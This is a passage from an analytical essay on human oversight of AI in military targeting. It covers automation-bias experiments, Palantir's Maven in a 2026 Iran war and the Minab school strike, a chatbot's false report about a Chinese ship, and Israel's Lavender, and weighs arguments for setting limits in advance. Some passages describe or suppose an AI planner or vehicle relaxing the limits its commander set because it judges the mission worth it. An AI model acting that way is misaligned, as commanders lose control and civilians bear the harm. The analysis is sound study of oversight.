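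The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The labels were also of limited use because the experimenters had told the trainees that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label on a rifle did not show whether its owner meant to use it. The software described objects but did not recommend shooting, so the result fits the air-defence and "sensor to shooter" experiments, in which wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information.

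In a field study, US military cadets had much longer to get used to their adviser. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, assigned 62 cadets to work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a person. Both gave the same kind of help in a simulated command centre. Afterwards, each cadet faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving the civilians would lead to about six million deaths, compared with about four million for saving the soldiers.

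The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer (49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human). The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Cadets therefore showed neither a preference for the machine nor an aversion to it. But with groups of 41 and 21, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. Tossell and colleagues also could not tell whether anyone trusted the adviser too much, because the dilemma has no agreed answer. The double reversals are still worrying, because if advice can change a person's view of how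 many civilians to sacrifice and then change it back within one sitting, whoever decides the software's last recommendation has considerable influence.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in many ways, but much of the conflict makes sense once one asks what people could judge for themselves.

| Experiment | What people had to go on | Effect of the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|
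| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the person they might shoot | None detected |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Visible features of an aircraft | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice, the public more often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence from the adviser, sometimes in more detail | Fewer approvals than with a human adviser |
| Tossell and colleagues | Their own values | About half moved, as with a human adviser |
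| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a symbol shown for less than a second | Most gave way |

People mostly kept to their own evidence when it was good, and mostly gave way to the AI when they had almost none. The soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* don't fit this pattern neatly, because they depended on their adviser for information and were still wary of the machine. But they could refuse to approve a strike without knowing what was in the building.

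Given this pattern, goal-level tasking could make operators defer more to the AI even if their attitude to AI did not change, because it delegates the choice of target. An operator who writes a detailed order has studied the warehouse, and so is in a similar position to the Australian trainees, who could see the person in front of them. If the operator gives only an objective, they may know the warehouse only through the planner's reports, which puts them closer to Holbrook's participants.

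These experiments don't establish that soldiers resist AI more than civilians do. Cadets did resist wrong advice better than the public, Israeli personnel preferred human officers, and the people who gave way to the robot were students and online volunteers. But those volunteers had the hardest task, which nobody has given to soldiers, and the cadets who faced the moral dilemma were no harder to sway than one might expect civilians to be. Most of the military participants outside Israel were also still in training. An officer with 20 years' experience might be better at spotting bad advice, or less familiar with how AI fails.

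Shereshevsky expects people to be reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and the soldiers' greater wariness about strikes with heavy collateral damage supports this. Yet Holbrook's participants deferred to the AI even after hearing that children could die. This may be because the soldiers could feel that rejecting a proposed strike was the cautious choice, while Holbrook's participants had no such option, since sparing an enemy would also kill civilians.

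Holbrook's participants were also harder to persuade that civilians were enemies than that enemies were civilians. Perhaps people are slower to trust a machine when it recommends killing than when it recommends holding fire. Researchers could test this by having the Israeli replica recommend against some strikes and seeing whether soldiers accept that advice more readily. If they do, aversion would protect people near a target from a planner that is too aggressive. It would protect them less if the planner wrongly reported that a building was empty, because soldiers would hear that report as reassurance rather than an instruction to kill.

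**Time pressure** explains less than one might expect. Holbrook's participants saw the symbols only briefly but had unlimited time to answer, and they deferred the most. Cadets at West Point had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft, yet they seldom followed wrong advice. The cockpit experiments suggest that competing work matters more than a short deadline, but neither Holbrook's participants nor the cadets had to answer a radio or follow a second mission.

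**Repetition.** Participants made only ten or 12 decisions in the aircraft, robot and video experiments. Half the West Point cadets finished the entire survey within 12 minutes, whereas complacency in the 1993 flight simulation took about 20 minutes to appear. The advice was also right only about half the time, and participants got no feedback that would have let them learn this. An operator whose planner has been right 300 times in a row has a much better reason to stop checking. Tossell's cadets had three months with their adviser, but the study tested them on a single dilemma at the end and had no comparison group with a new adviser.

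### What a single recommendation cannot test

In nearly all these experiments, the adviser gave its opinion and the participant then had to respond, which is a fair test of commission errors. Together, the results support a limited form of the fifth claim, that some people follow bad advice about whom to kill, particularly when they can't judge for themselves. They contradict the stronger version, that soldiers approve whatever the software proposes.

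These experiments barely test the claim that people watch reliable automation less, which concerns what people miss when the automation gives no prompt. The West Point cadets could not make an omission error because they could not revise their answers in rounds without advice. In the other experiments, too, participants were already paying attention because they had to answer a question on the screen. A soldier who is suspicious of every recommendation may still fail to notice the families missing from the planner's output.

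The researchers also didn't count how many alternatives people considered. Participants could approve or refuse a strike, but they could not propose the rail siding. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. A commander who distrusts the software can reject the building it highlights, but still won't know from that which buildings the software left out.

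These experiments cannot test the claim about taking over, which requires a plan that fails while it is under way, or the claim about organisations, which requires years of records. But they do suggest how aversion might affect organisations. If operators keep rejecting recommendations that turn out to be sound, their commanders have a reason to discourage refusals or remove the operators' veto. *What is Human in Judgment?* raises a related possibility, that standing procedures could direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the people who wrote the procedures, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it.

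Researchers could come closer to real working conditions by having officers supervise an AI planner for several shifts while doing other work. The planner would be right nearly every time, but the experimenters would plant a few bad recommendations and a few dangers that it failed to report. They could then measure how often the same officers accepted the bad recommendations and how often they missed the unreported dangers. Officers might well be sceptical of strikes they were asked to approve but still miss dangers that the planner had not reported.

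Such an experiment would also need a realistic number of targets. Shereshevsky worries that AI will remove a practical limit on destruction, a theoretical argument developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany and separate from the experiments. The law permits but does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and they have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. To illustrate, Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts who find 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day.

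At that rate the system would generate 18,250 targets a year. Suppose officers approved 80% of the targets from human analysts but, being extremely averse to AI, only 10% of the system's. They would approve 80 strikes on the analysts' targets and 1,825 on the system's. An officer who reviewed all 50 of the day's targets in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each.

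## Maven in the 2026 Iran war: approving targets at machine pace

The US military struck 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, made this pace possible. One of the first day's targets was a school. The war is the closest so far to a combat test of the critics' argument, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the school strike by late October, and much of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

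### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) writes that the present system also takes in data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven brings data together in one program, suggests possible targets, and helps staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for each attack. Staff then plan the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for the system. It helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, The New York Times (2026) reported.

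People still make several of the targeting decisions. Analysts usually put a fixed site such as a naval base on a target list long before any war, and military lawyers examine the list. Reviewers recheck the target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A commander then decides whether to attack.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select targets independently. Both statements can be true, because software that moves a site to the top of a long list influences which sites people consider without ordering an attack. Maven is both an information aid and a decision aid in the terms of the earlier planning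 experiments, where wrong recommendations from decision aids did the most damage.

In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran, and the best-known error of the war did not come from misreading an image.

### Minutes per target

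In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, reported that an American army corps using Maven in a series of exercises could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has published the number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign, so the table below is only an illustration. It assumes 1,000 targets and reviewers who spend 12 hours a day solely on review.

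| Reviewers | Days available | People who check each target | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One | One | 14 minutes |
| 20 | Two | One | 29 minutes |
| 20 | Two | Two | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | One | Two | 12 hours |

The real reviewers may have had more time than the first three rows suggest, because analysts had studied many of the fixed targets over several years. But a review that relies on that earlier work can miss the errors in it. Fourteen minutes is enough time to search the internet for a building's name, but not to watch a day of surveillance video. Even 12 hours would help little if the reviewer only reread the record that contains the mistake.

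Even a very accurate target list can lead to mistaken strikes when the number of targets is large. If one target in 1,000 were mislabeled, a first day like this one would include an average of one strike on a mislabeled target, and 13,500 strikes would include 13 or 14.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in the southern city of Minab. The school had once been part of the base, but satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest. The provincial governor, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the strike came at around 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began.

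A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian officials reported 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults (KEYT).

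The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which oversees US military operations in the Middle East, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

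Press accounts of the UN report seem to disagree about intent. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission believed US forces had deliberately targeted the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes the forces as reckless. The two accounts are consistent if the planners chose the building because they wrongly believed it was military. Amnesty International likewise found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

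### What went wrong before the launch

The best account of how the school was mistaken for a Revolutionary Guard facility comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

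The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and Albergotti adds that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The New York Times suggests that nobody had updated the label partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) gives a different account, from three people who spoke to CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, but officials ignored repeated prompts to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency". If they are right, the software worked in part and people overrode it. That is close to the opposite of automation bias, which would have led them to take the alerts seriously.

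ProPublica reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, though the military refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. There are therefore four possible explanations, each with some support.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Records still labelled the school as a military site | Why the label survived for about ten years |
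| Pressure for speed | Officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence | Who decided this, and for how many targets |
| Commanders' rules and staffing | Cuts to the civilian-harm team, which did not assess the site | Whether a full team would have examined this site |
| Automation bias | Some staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Whether they would have checked a handwritten list more carefully |

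All four could be true, and any of the first three could have led to the strike without the fourth. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a target no AI system had recommended, and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such a mistake did not show that the embassy had moved.

Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, said in March that people were to blame for Minab and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. They were right that a person wrote the label, but they were largely describing how the military usually selects targets. According to the later account from inside the review, Maven passed the old label on as a recommendation and other people approved it, so it makes little sense to attribute the error to only humans or only AI.

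Bloomberg's sources may also have had reasons to stress overconfidence in Maven, since that explanation spreads the blame among many junior staff and draws attention away from whoever ignored the alerts. The inquiry, led by a general from outside the chain of command (Lawfare), could help settle this. Central Command received the findings in April. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. A useful report would include how many first-day targets carried the same kind of alert, how many of those targets staff rechecked, and how long each recheck took.

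### Repairs to the system

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. The military also added more public information and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

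These repairs are sensible, and they would probably have caught a school that appeared in business listings. But a reviewer who knows that Maven searches for schools has less reason to look for one personally when it raises no alert, so the buildings that Maven misses may now get less attention than before. The students in Skitka's study often missed what their automated aid failed to flag. More alerts will not help if officials can ignore them when they are in a hurry. Central Command could test for both problems by planting a few mislabelled buildings in its exercises and counting how many its reviewers catch, with and without a flag.

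One terrible strike cannot show whether Maven makes wars more or less dangerous for civilians. Albergotti compares the reaction to Minab with the reaction to crashes of self-driving cars, which can end a whole programme even if the cars are safer on average. Nobody has shown that Maven is safer on average. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the system's early use there, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by comparing harm before and after.

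### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a mistake from the same war that had nearly led to a confrontation with China. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

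Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources for the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment.

Keating calls the analyst's report a textbook case of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, who apparently accepted a wrong answer about a manifest that someone could have read, but it doesn't fit the officers who sent the aircraft. They had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that they knew a chatbot had produced it. Like the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes, they trusted a colleague. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have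 made no difference unless the report had included the source of its conclusion.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. The standard format made this worse, because readers had learned to associate it with checks that had not been done.

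The episode is also evidence that human review can work, since people discovered the error before anyone boarded the ship, though very late and after someone had a reason to look. One building among 1,000 targets in a day is less likely to get a second look than a proposal to board a Chinese ship, which is an unusual event. CNN did not say how many other false reports passed through the system without leading to anything dramatic enough to expose them.

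### Lavender and the order not to check

The accusation that soldiers merely approve what AI proposes became widely known through reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that early in the war, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the targets it generated, although it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

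The Israeli military disputed this in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described its rules while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Neither side has released records of how long the checks took or how many names analysts rejected.

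In the later Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system, personnel approved fewer strikes when the advice came from software, which counts against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to AI. The experiment cannot show what happened in Gaza in 2023, where the officers say they were under orders. According to +972, the army authorised wide use of Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names found them about 90% accurate, and from then on did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. If that is true, a success did lead to more delegation, as the fourth claim predicts, but through a decision by the army.

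If officers skipped checks because they were ordered to, the cause was obedience rather than complacency, and training in automation bias would not have helped. +972's sources also said that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. Under such a rule, many civilians would die even if Lavender never made a mistake and analysts checked every name. The high death toll in Gaza is therefore weak evidence about how carefully anyone reviewed Lavender's output.

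### When every target is lawful

Minab and the allegations about Lavender concern people who should not have been targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are more worried about targets that the law allows. Armies have spared many of these partly because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that software that finds targets quickly removes this constraint, bringing armies closer to the limits of what international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, allows.

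The rule of proportionality does not prevent this. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it applies to each attack separately, not to the total harm. Suppose each strike on a minor depot is expected to kill one civilian, and lawyers consider every strike proportionate. An army that can find 100 depots would kill about 100 civilians, and one that can find 5,000 would kill about 5,000. Neither army would have broken the law or made an error that a more careful reviewer would have caught.

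The argument therefore does not depend on any of the five claims about control. The officers could be alert, well trained and able to stop any strike, and still approve far more destruction than before because they had many more opportunities to strike. The kind of oversight that would have saved the school in Minab would do little to reduce that destruction.

Whether faster targeting leads to more strikes depends on what was limiting armies before. If an air force already knows of more targets than it has missiles for, finding more changes which ones it hits, not how many. Shereshevsky accepts that states in a bitter urban war might destroy just as much even if they were limited to what human analysts could do. The first day in Iran shows that an army with fast software can strike a great many targets, but not how many it would have struck without the software.

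Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting practice, a legal adviser judges whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser judges whether they should. No fixed rule settles the second question, because the answer depends on allies, local people and the eventual peace. Software can help apply a rule to 1,000 buildings, but a policy adviser with 14 minutes for each may have time to look for a reason not to strike it and little time to consider whether the campaign needs to strike the others.

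Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on these systems, such as presuming a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing strikes only on high-value targets. Either rule would restore some of the restraint that slower targeting used to provide. Shereshevsky concedes that states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

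### Nominating a target and planning a mission

Maven nominated targets and helped choose weapons, and people approved the results before anything was launched, so it was not the AI planner in the critics' argument. In the invented strike, it would suggest the southern warehouse and a suitable bomb, and the operator would still have a particular building to look at. This is a real advantage, because a nomination is a claim about one place that a person can check. At Minab, one internet search could have shown that the claim was wrong.

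A whole plan is harder to challenge than a single target because its parts depend on one another. If the operator rejects one warehouse, the AI planner may have to change the route, the hour and the number of drones. The more work that would have to be redone, the more reason the operator has to approve the plan despite doubts. A planner that can also revise the mission in flight may choose a building after the operator has given approval, which leaves no one the 24 to 48 hours that American reviewers normally have before a strike.

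The war in Iran therefore offers evidence about how people approve recommendations, but almost none about how they take over a plan that is failing. According to Albergotti's sources, Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning in future, including suggesting strategies and perhaps making targeting decisions. A commander who wants to attack 40 buildings with Maven sees 40 nominations, but one who asks an AI planner to disable a navy may be asked to approve a single plan, once, with a school among its many targets.

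## Setting limits in advance: delegation as command, and the rules that depend on it

Before an AI planner starts work on a plan to disable a navy, the commander can rule out every target outside the naval bases, confine the attack to one night and cap the number of strikes. Defenders of goal-level tasking think commanders should exercise control through these decisions rather than relying on approving the finished plan. If they are right, it matters much less whether anyone is paying close attention during the attack.

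### Command without constant control

Hepworth and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between command and control in Australian military doctrine. Command involves making decisions, leading and answering for the result, while control concerns how others carry out the orders. They define meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a machine's actions and being able to intervene. They argue that this standard suits machines with little autonomy but leads to micromanagement of more capable ones. In their view, commanders should instead set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leave the rest to the machine.

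They give three practical reasons. Constant oversight needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or exploit. It also slows the machine down, and speed is much of the reason for having it. Finally, armies already assign responsibility through command, and nobody expects a general to supervise every platoon. The point about jamming is the hardest for critics to answer, because limits set before launch still apply when the link is lost and even a perfectly alert supervisor can do nothing.

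A fictional mission shows how a commander can set limits in advance. Under fire, the commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. When it raises too much dust, it slows down on its own authority, adding 2% to 3% to the journey time. Then a fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves the detour when the report arrives.

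Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate, and it probably is when a casualty needs surgery. In the invented strike, the operator orders the drones to turn back if anyone is within 200 metres. Suppose they lose contact and detect people at 150 metres, and the planner concludes that the purpose of the mission justifies an exception. The operator could approve that afterwards too, but only after the bomb had gone off. Some limits have to be absolute and others flexible, and the commander in the story does not specify in the order which are which.

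### A thermostat and an anti-tank weapon

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) goes further and defends weapons that nobody can redirect or recall after launch. The owner of a thermostat controls the temperature without thinking about each adjustment. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people need to be in the policy loop.

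Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations, and may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The person deploying it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are at home. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before the weapon attacks. Each choice rules out a group of mistakes before launch. Armies already accept this kind of control when they fire long-range artillery or lay anti-tank mines. Wood adds that requiring human control over every individual attack would forbid missile defences that have been in service for decades.

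The argument holds only if users understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and narrowly limit where and when it can operate. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

Even so, this idea of control is undemanding. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but is using it with gross negligence. That is hard to reconcile with the condition that users must be able to foresee the results. It also means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still endanger everyone nearby. Wood relies on other rules of war to forbid such uses, but many critics wanted the standard of meaningful human control to forbid them.

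Wood's other distinction, between "will-extending" systems that carry out what the user has already decided and "will-offloading" systems that lead the user to stop deciding, gives the critics unexpected support. To deploy the anti-tank weapon responsibly, a person has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and conditions. Decision-support software gives its answer first, and the person responds to it. Wood therefore treats such software as the typical case of offloading, even when a person makes every choice to strike, though good design and training can reduce the problem. An autonomous weapon with tight limits could then be under better human control than software whose recommendations need a person's approval.

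The flight-planning experiments support the point about order, since pilots who saw the computer's route early judged the situation differently. But Wood reports no experiment, and the Israeli soldiers who approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from software still seem to have been making their own decisions.

Whether the use of an AI planner meets Wood's standard depends on what the operator has already decided. An operator who names the warehouse and leaves the route to the planner is extending a decision already made. An operator who asks only for the shelling to stop has not considered any building or its neighbours, and so has not done the thinking that Wood requires. Wood's argument therefore supports limited delegation, but gives little support to orders that state only an objective. If the planner also fills in the limits, including the area, the hours and the acceptable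 harm, and the operator clicks to accept them, the operator is back to approving a recommendation.

### Orders written for a time when nobody can intervene

Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to work out what the limits should be. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would state what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow.

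Before signing a directive, a commander would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, with advice from experts. Simulations would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds, such as a defence against cyberattacks, so that the commander could consider each decision. They would speed up an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. This is a sensible response to Bainbridge's finding that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long, because commanders would think hard for a limited time, when they could stop, discuss and try again. Investigators could also compare the directive with what the system did.

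Devitt borrows a demanding standard of consent from medicine, where a patient's directive carries more weight if it follows repeated conversations with doctors, and misleading information can undermine it. By the same reasoning, a commander who receives only facts that suit someone else's purpose cannot take full responsibility for their own directive. An operator who signs standing limits without seeing how the planner estimates the number of people in a building would be in much the same position.

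Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but much evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and people struggle to plan for them in enough depth. War is not much more predictable. Devitt replies that armies can restrict a machine to a few functions that they can plan for, and that the machine will not depart from what the commander authorised.

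Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle departed from what its commander had authorised, and they counted that as a success. The two defences of command conflict here. If the machine keeps strictly to its limits, the commander can predict what it will do, but the plan may fail when circumstances change. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. But if the machine may relax its limits for the sake of the mission, no one can predict from the signed directive what it will do.

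A medical directive also has a relative or doctor to interpret it in light of what has happened since it was written, and the results are still often poor. Nobody could do this for an advance control directive while the system was out of contact. Devitt considers another difference, that commanders, unlike patients, decide about other people's bodies, and answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. That risk may make them careful, but the families in the warehouse would bear the worst consequences of a directive they had no part in writing.

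### The captain and the planner

Comparisons with mission command depend on how closely an AI planner resembles the captain who would otherwise receive the order. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether six principles of mission command from Western doctrine can apply to machines. In a 2020 assessment, the answer was yes for accepting risk, no for mutual trust, and mixed for understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change the four mixed answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, but still answer no for mutual trust.

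They justify the change largely with the story of a ground vehicle that understands its orders. They say that the vehicle is fictional and that researchers still neither measure nor define machine understanding. The story therefore cannot show that real machines understand their orders. The revised table is better evidence of what a command relationship would require than of what any planner can do.

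A colonel can leave a great deal unsaid when giving orders to a captain who has trained with the colonel, heard last week's arguments and seen the town, as captains usually have. For example, the colonel may not need to say that the unit must not burn down the bakery beside the ammunition store. A planner built on a language model may have more information than the captain about military history and bombs, but it won't have what the unit learned yesterday unless someone has recorded it in a form the planner can use. Defenders of delegating planning to AI propose training and certifying the system beforehand and having it repeat the order back in its own words. Repeating an order can expose a misunderstanding of what the commander said, but it is less likely to reveal something nobody thought to say.

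**Questioning and refusing.** A planner can question an order, as the vehicle in the story did when it offered alternatives and asked for guidance, and software can decline a task that breaks its rules. A captain can also refuse an order that everyone higher up considers acceptable, and the law requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Whether a planner would do the same depends on how its makers and the army have set it up, and an army has an obvious reason to prefer software that complies. Testing could show how a planner responds to the bad orders that testers think of, but not how it would respond to one they didn't anticipate.

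No court can punish software. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions always lead up to the use of a machine, so there is always a chain of responsible people. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be to blame, but it does not replace the captain's part in preventing the error. A captain who receives a goal from a colonel has a personal reason to check the warehouse carefully, because both of them can face a court. If the colonel gives the goal to an AI planner instead, only the colonel is left to blame, and the colonel is farther from the warehouse.

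An AI planner might make fewer mistakes than human captains, who panic, misread maps and sometimes take revenge. But forty copies of one planner may all misread the same kind of roof on the same night, while forty captains will usually make different mistakes, and a colonel who hears about one mistake can warn the other captains.

### Four limits on the river strike

The case for limits can rest on what they prevent, whether or not we treat the planner as a captain. In the version of the invented strike in which the planner chooses the target, the operator allows attacks on ammunition stores anywhere in the district for four days. A more careful operator could tighten that order in several ways.

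| Limit | Tighter order | Prevents | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The industrial estate only | A strike elsewhere in the district | A strike on the wrong building on the estate |
| Duration | One day instead of four | A strike on information that goes out of date after the first day | A strike on information that was wrong from the start |
| Target type | Ammunition stores, confirmed by two kinds of sensor | Many mistaken identifications | A strike on a shelter that looks like a store to both |
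| Number of attacks | One | A repeated mistake | The first mistake |

None of these limits would necessarily keep the drones away from the southern warehouse, where displaced families are sleeping, but together they can greatly reduce the risk, even if no one is watching a screen. Suppose the planner correctly identifies 20 ammunition stores on the first day, and that each building independently has a 1% chance per day of civilians moving in unnoticed. If the planner attacks one building after four days, the chance that civilians have moved in is about 4%. If it attacks all 20, the chance that at least one contains civilians is about 55%. Attacking after one day instead of four reduces these chances to 1% and about 18%.

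That is a strong reply to the claim that people watch reliable automation less. Limits reduce the harm that inattention can do, even though they don't make operators more attentive. They also apply whether soldiers trust the planner too much or too little, so the defenders have less need to show how well laboratory findings apply to lethal decisions. But people still write the limits, and they may overestimate the planner when they do.

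Limits do less to answer the claim that people search too little for a better plan. Writing them usefully makes the operator think about the district, but a limit also removes options. The rail siding where nobody lives is outside the industrial estate, so an operator who confines the attack to the estate to protect the rest of the district also rules out what may be the safest target.

Setting limits in advance has mixed benefits when people must take over from a failing plan. A mission that ends automatically after an hour leaves less to rescue, but someone then has to make a new plan, perhaps quickly. Setting good limits also takes knowledge that officers have traditionally gained by planning. Someone who has never matched a bomb to a building may not know whether 200 metres is a safe distance. If planning skills fade, the limits will probably get worse too. The Patriot's classification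 rules in 2003 were also fixed in advance, and they did not fit the threat from Iraq.

### When the limits themselves loosen

The remaining claim is that each success justifies handing over more. Because people can change limits, they can use this reasoning to loosen them. After the fictional evacuation, the records would show a 5% limit, a 7% detour, a grateful patient and the commander's approval, so the next commander might reasonably set the limit at 7%.

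The abort distance in the strike could shrink in the same way. Suppose drones keep turning back because of people near the edge of the 200-metre circle, and commanders respond by cutting the distance by a tenth of its current length. After ten such cuts, the distance is about 70 metres, and the area that must be clear of people is about an eighth of what it was. No single cut is larger than 20 metres, but perhaps nobody would have agreed to 70 metres at the outset.

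Good results are also poor evidence that the old limit was too strict. If a shorter distance led to a death once in 200 missions on average, a unit would still have a 78% chance of flying 50 missions without a death, and its commanders could then honestly report that the new distance had worked every time.

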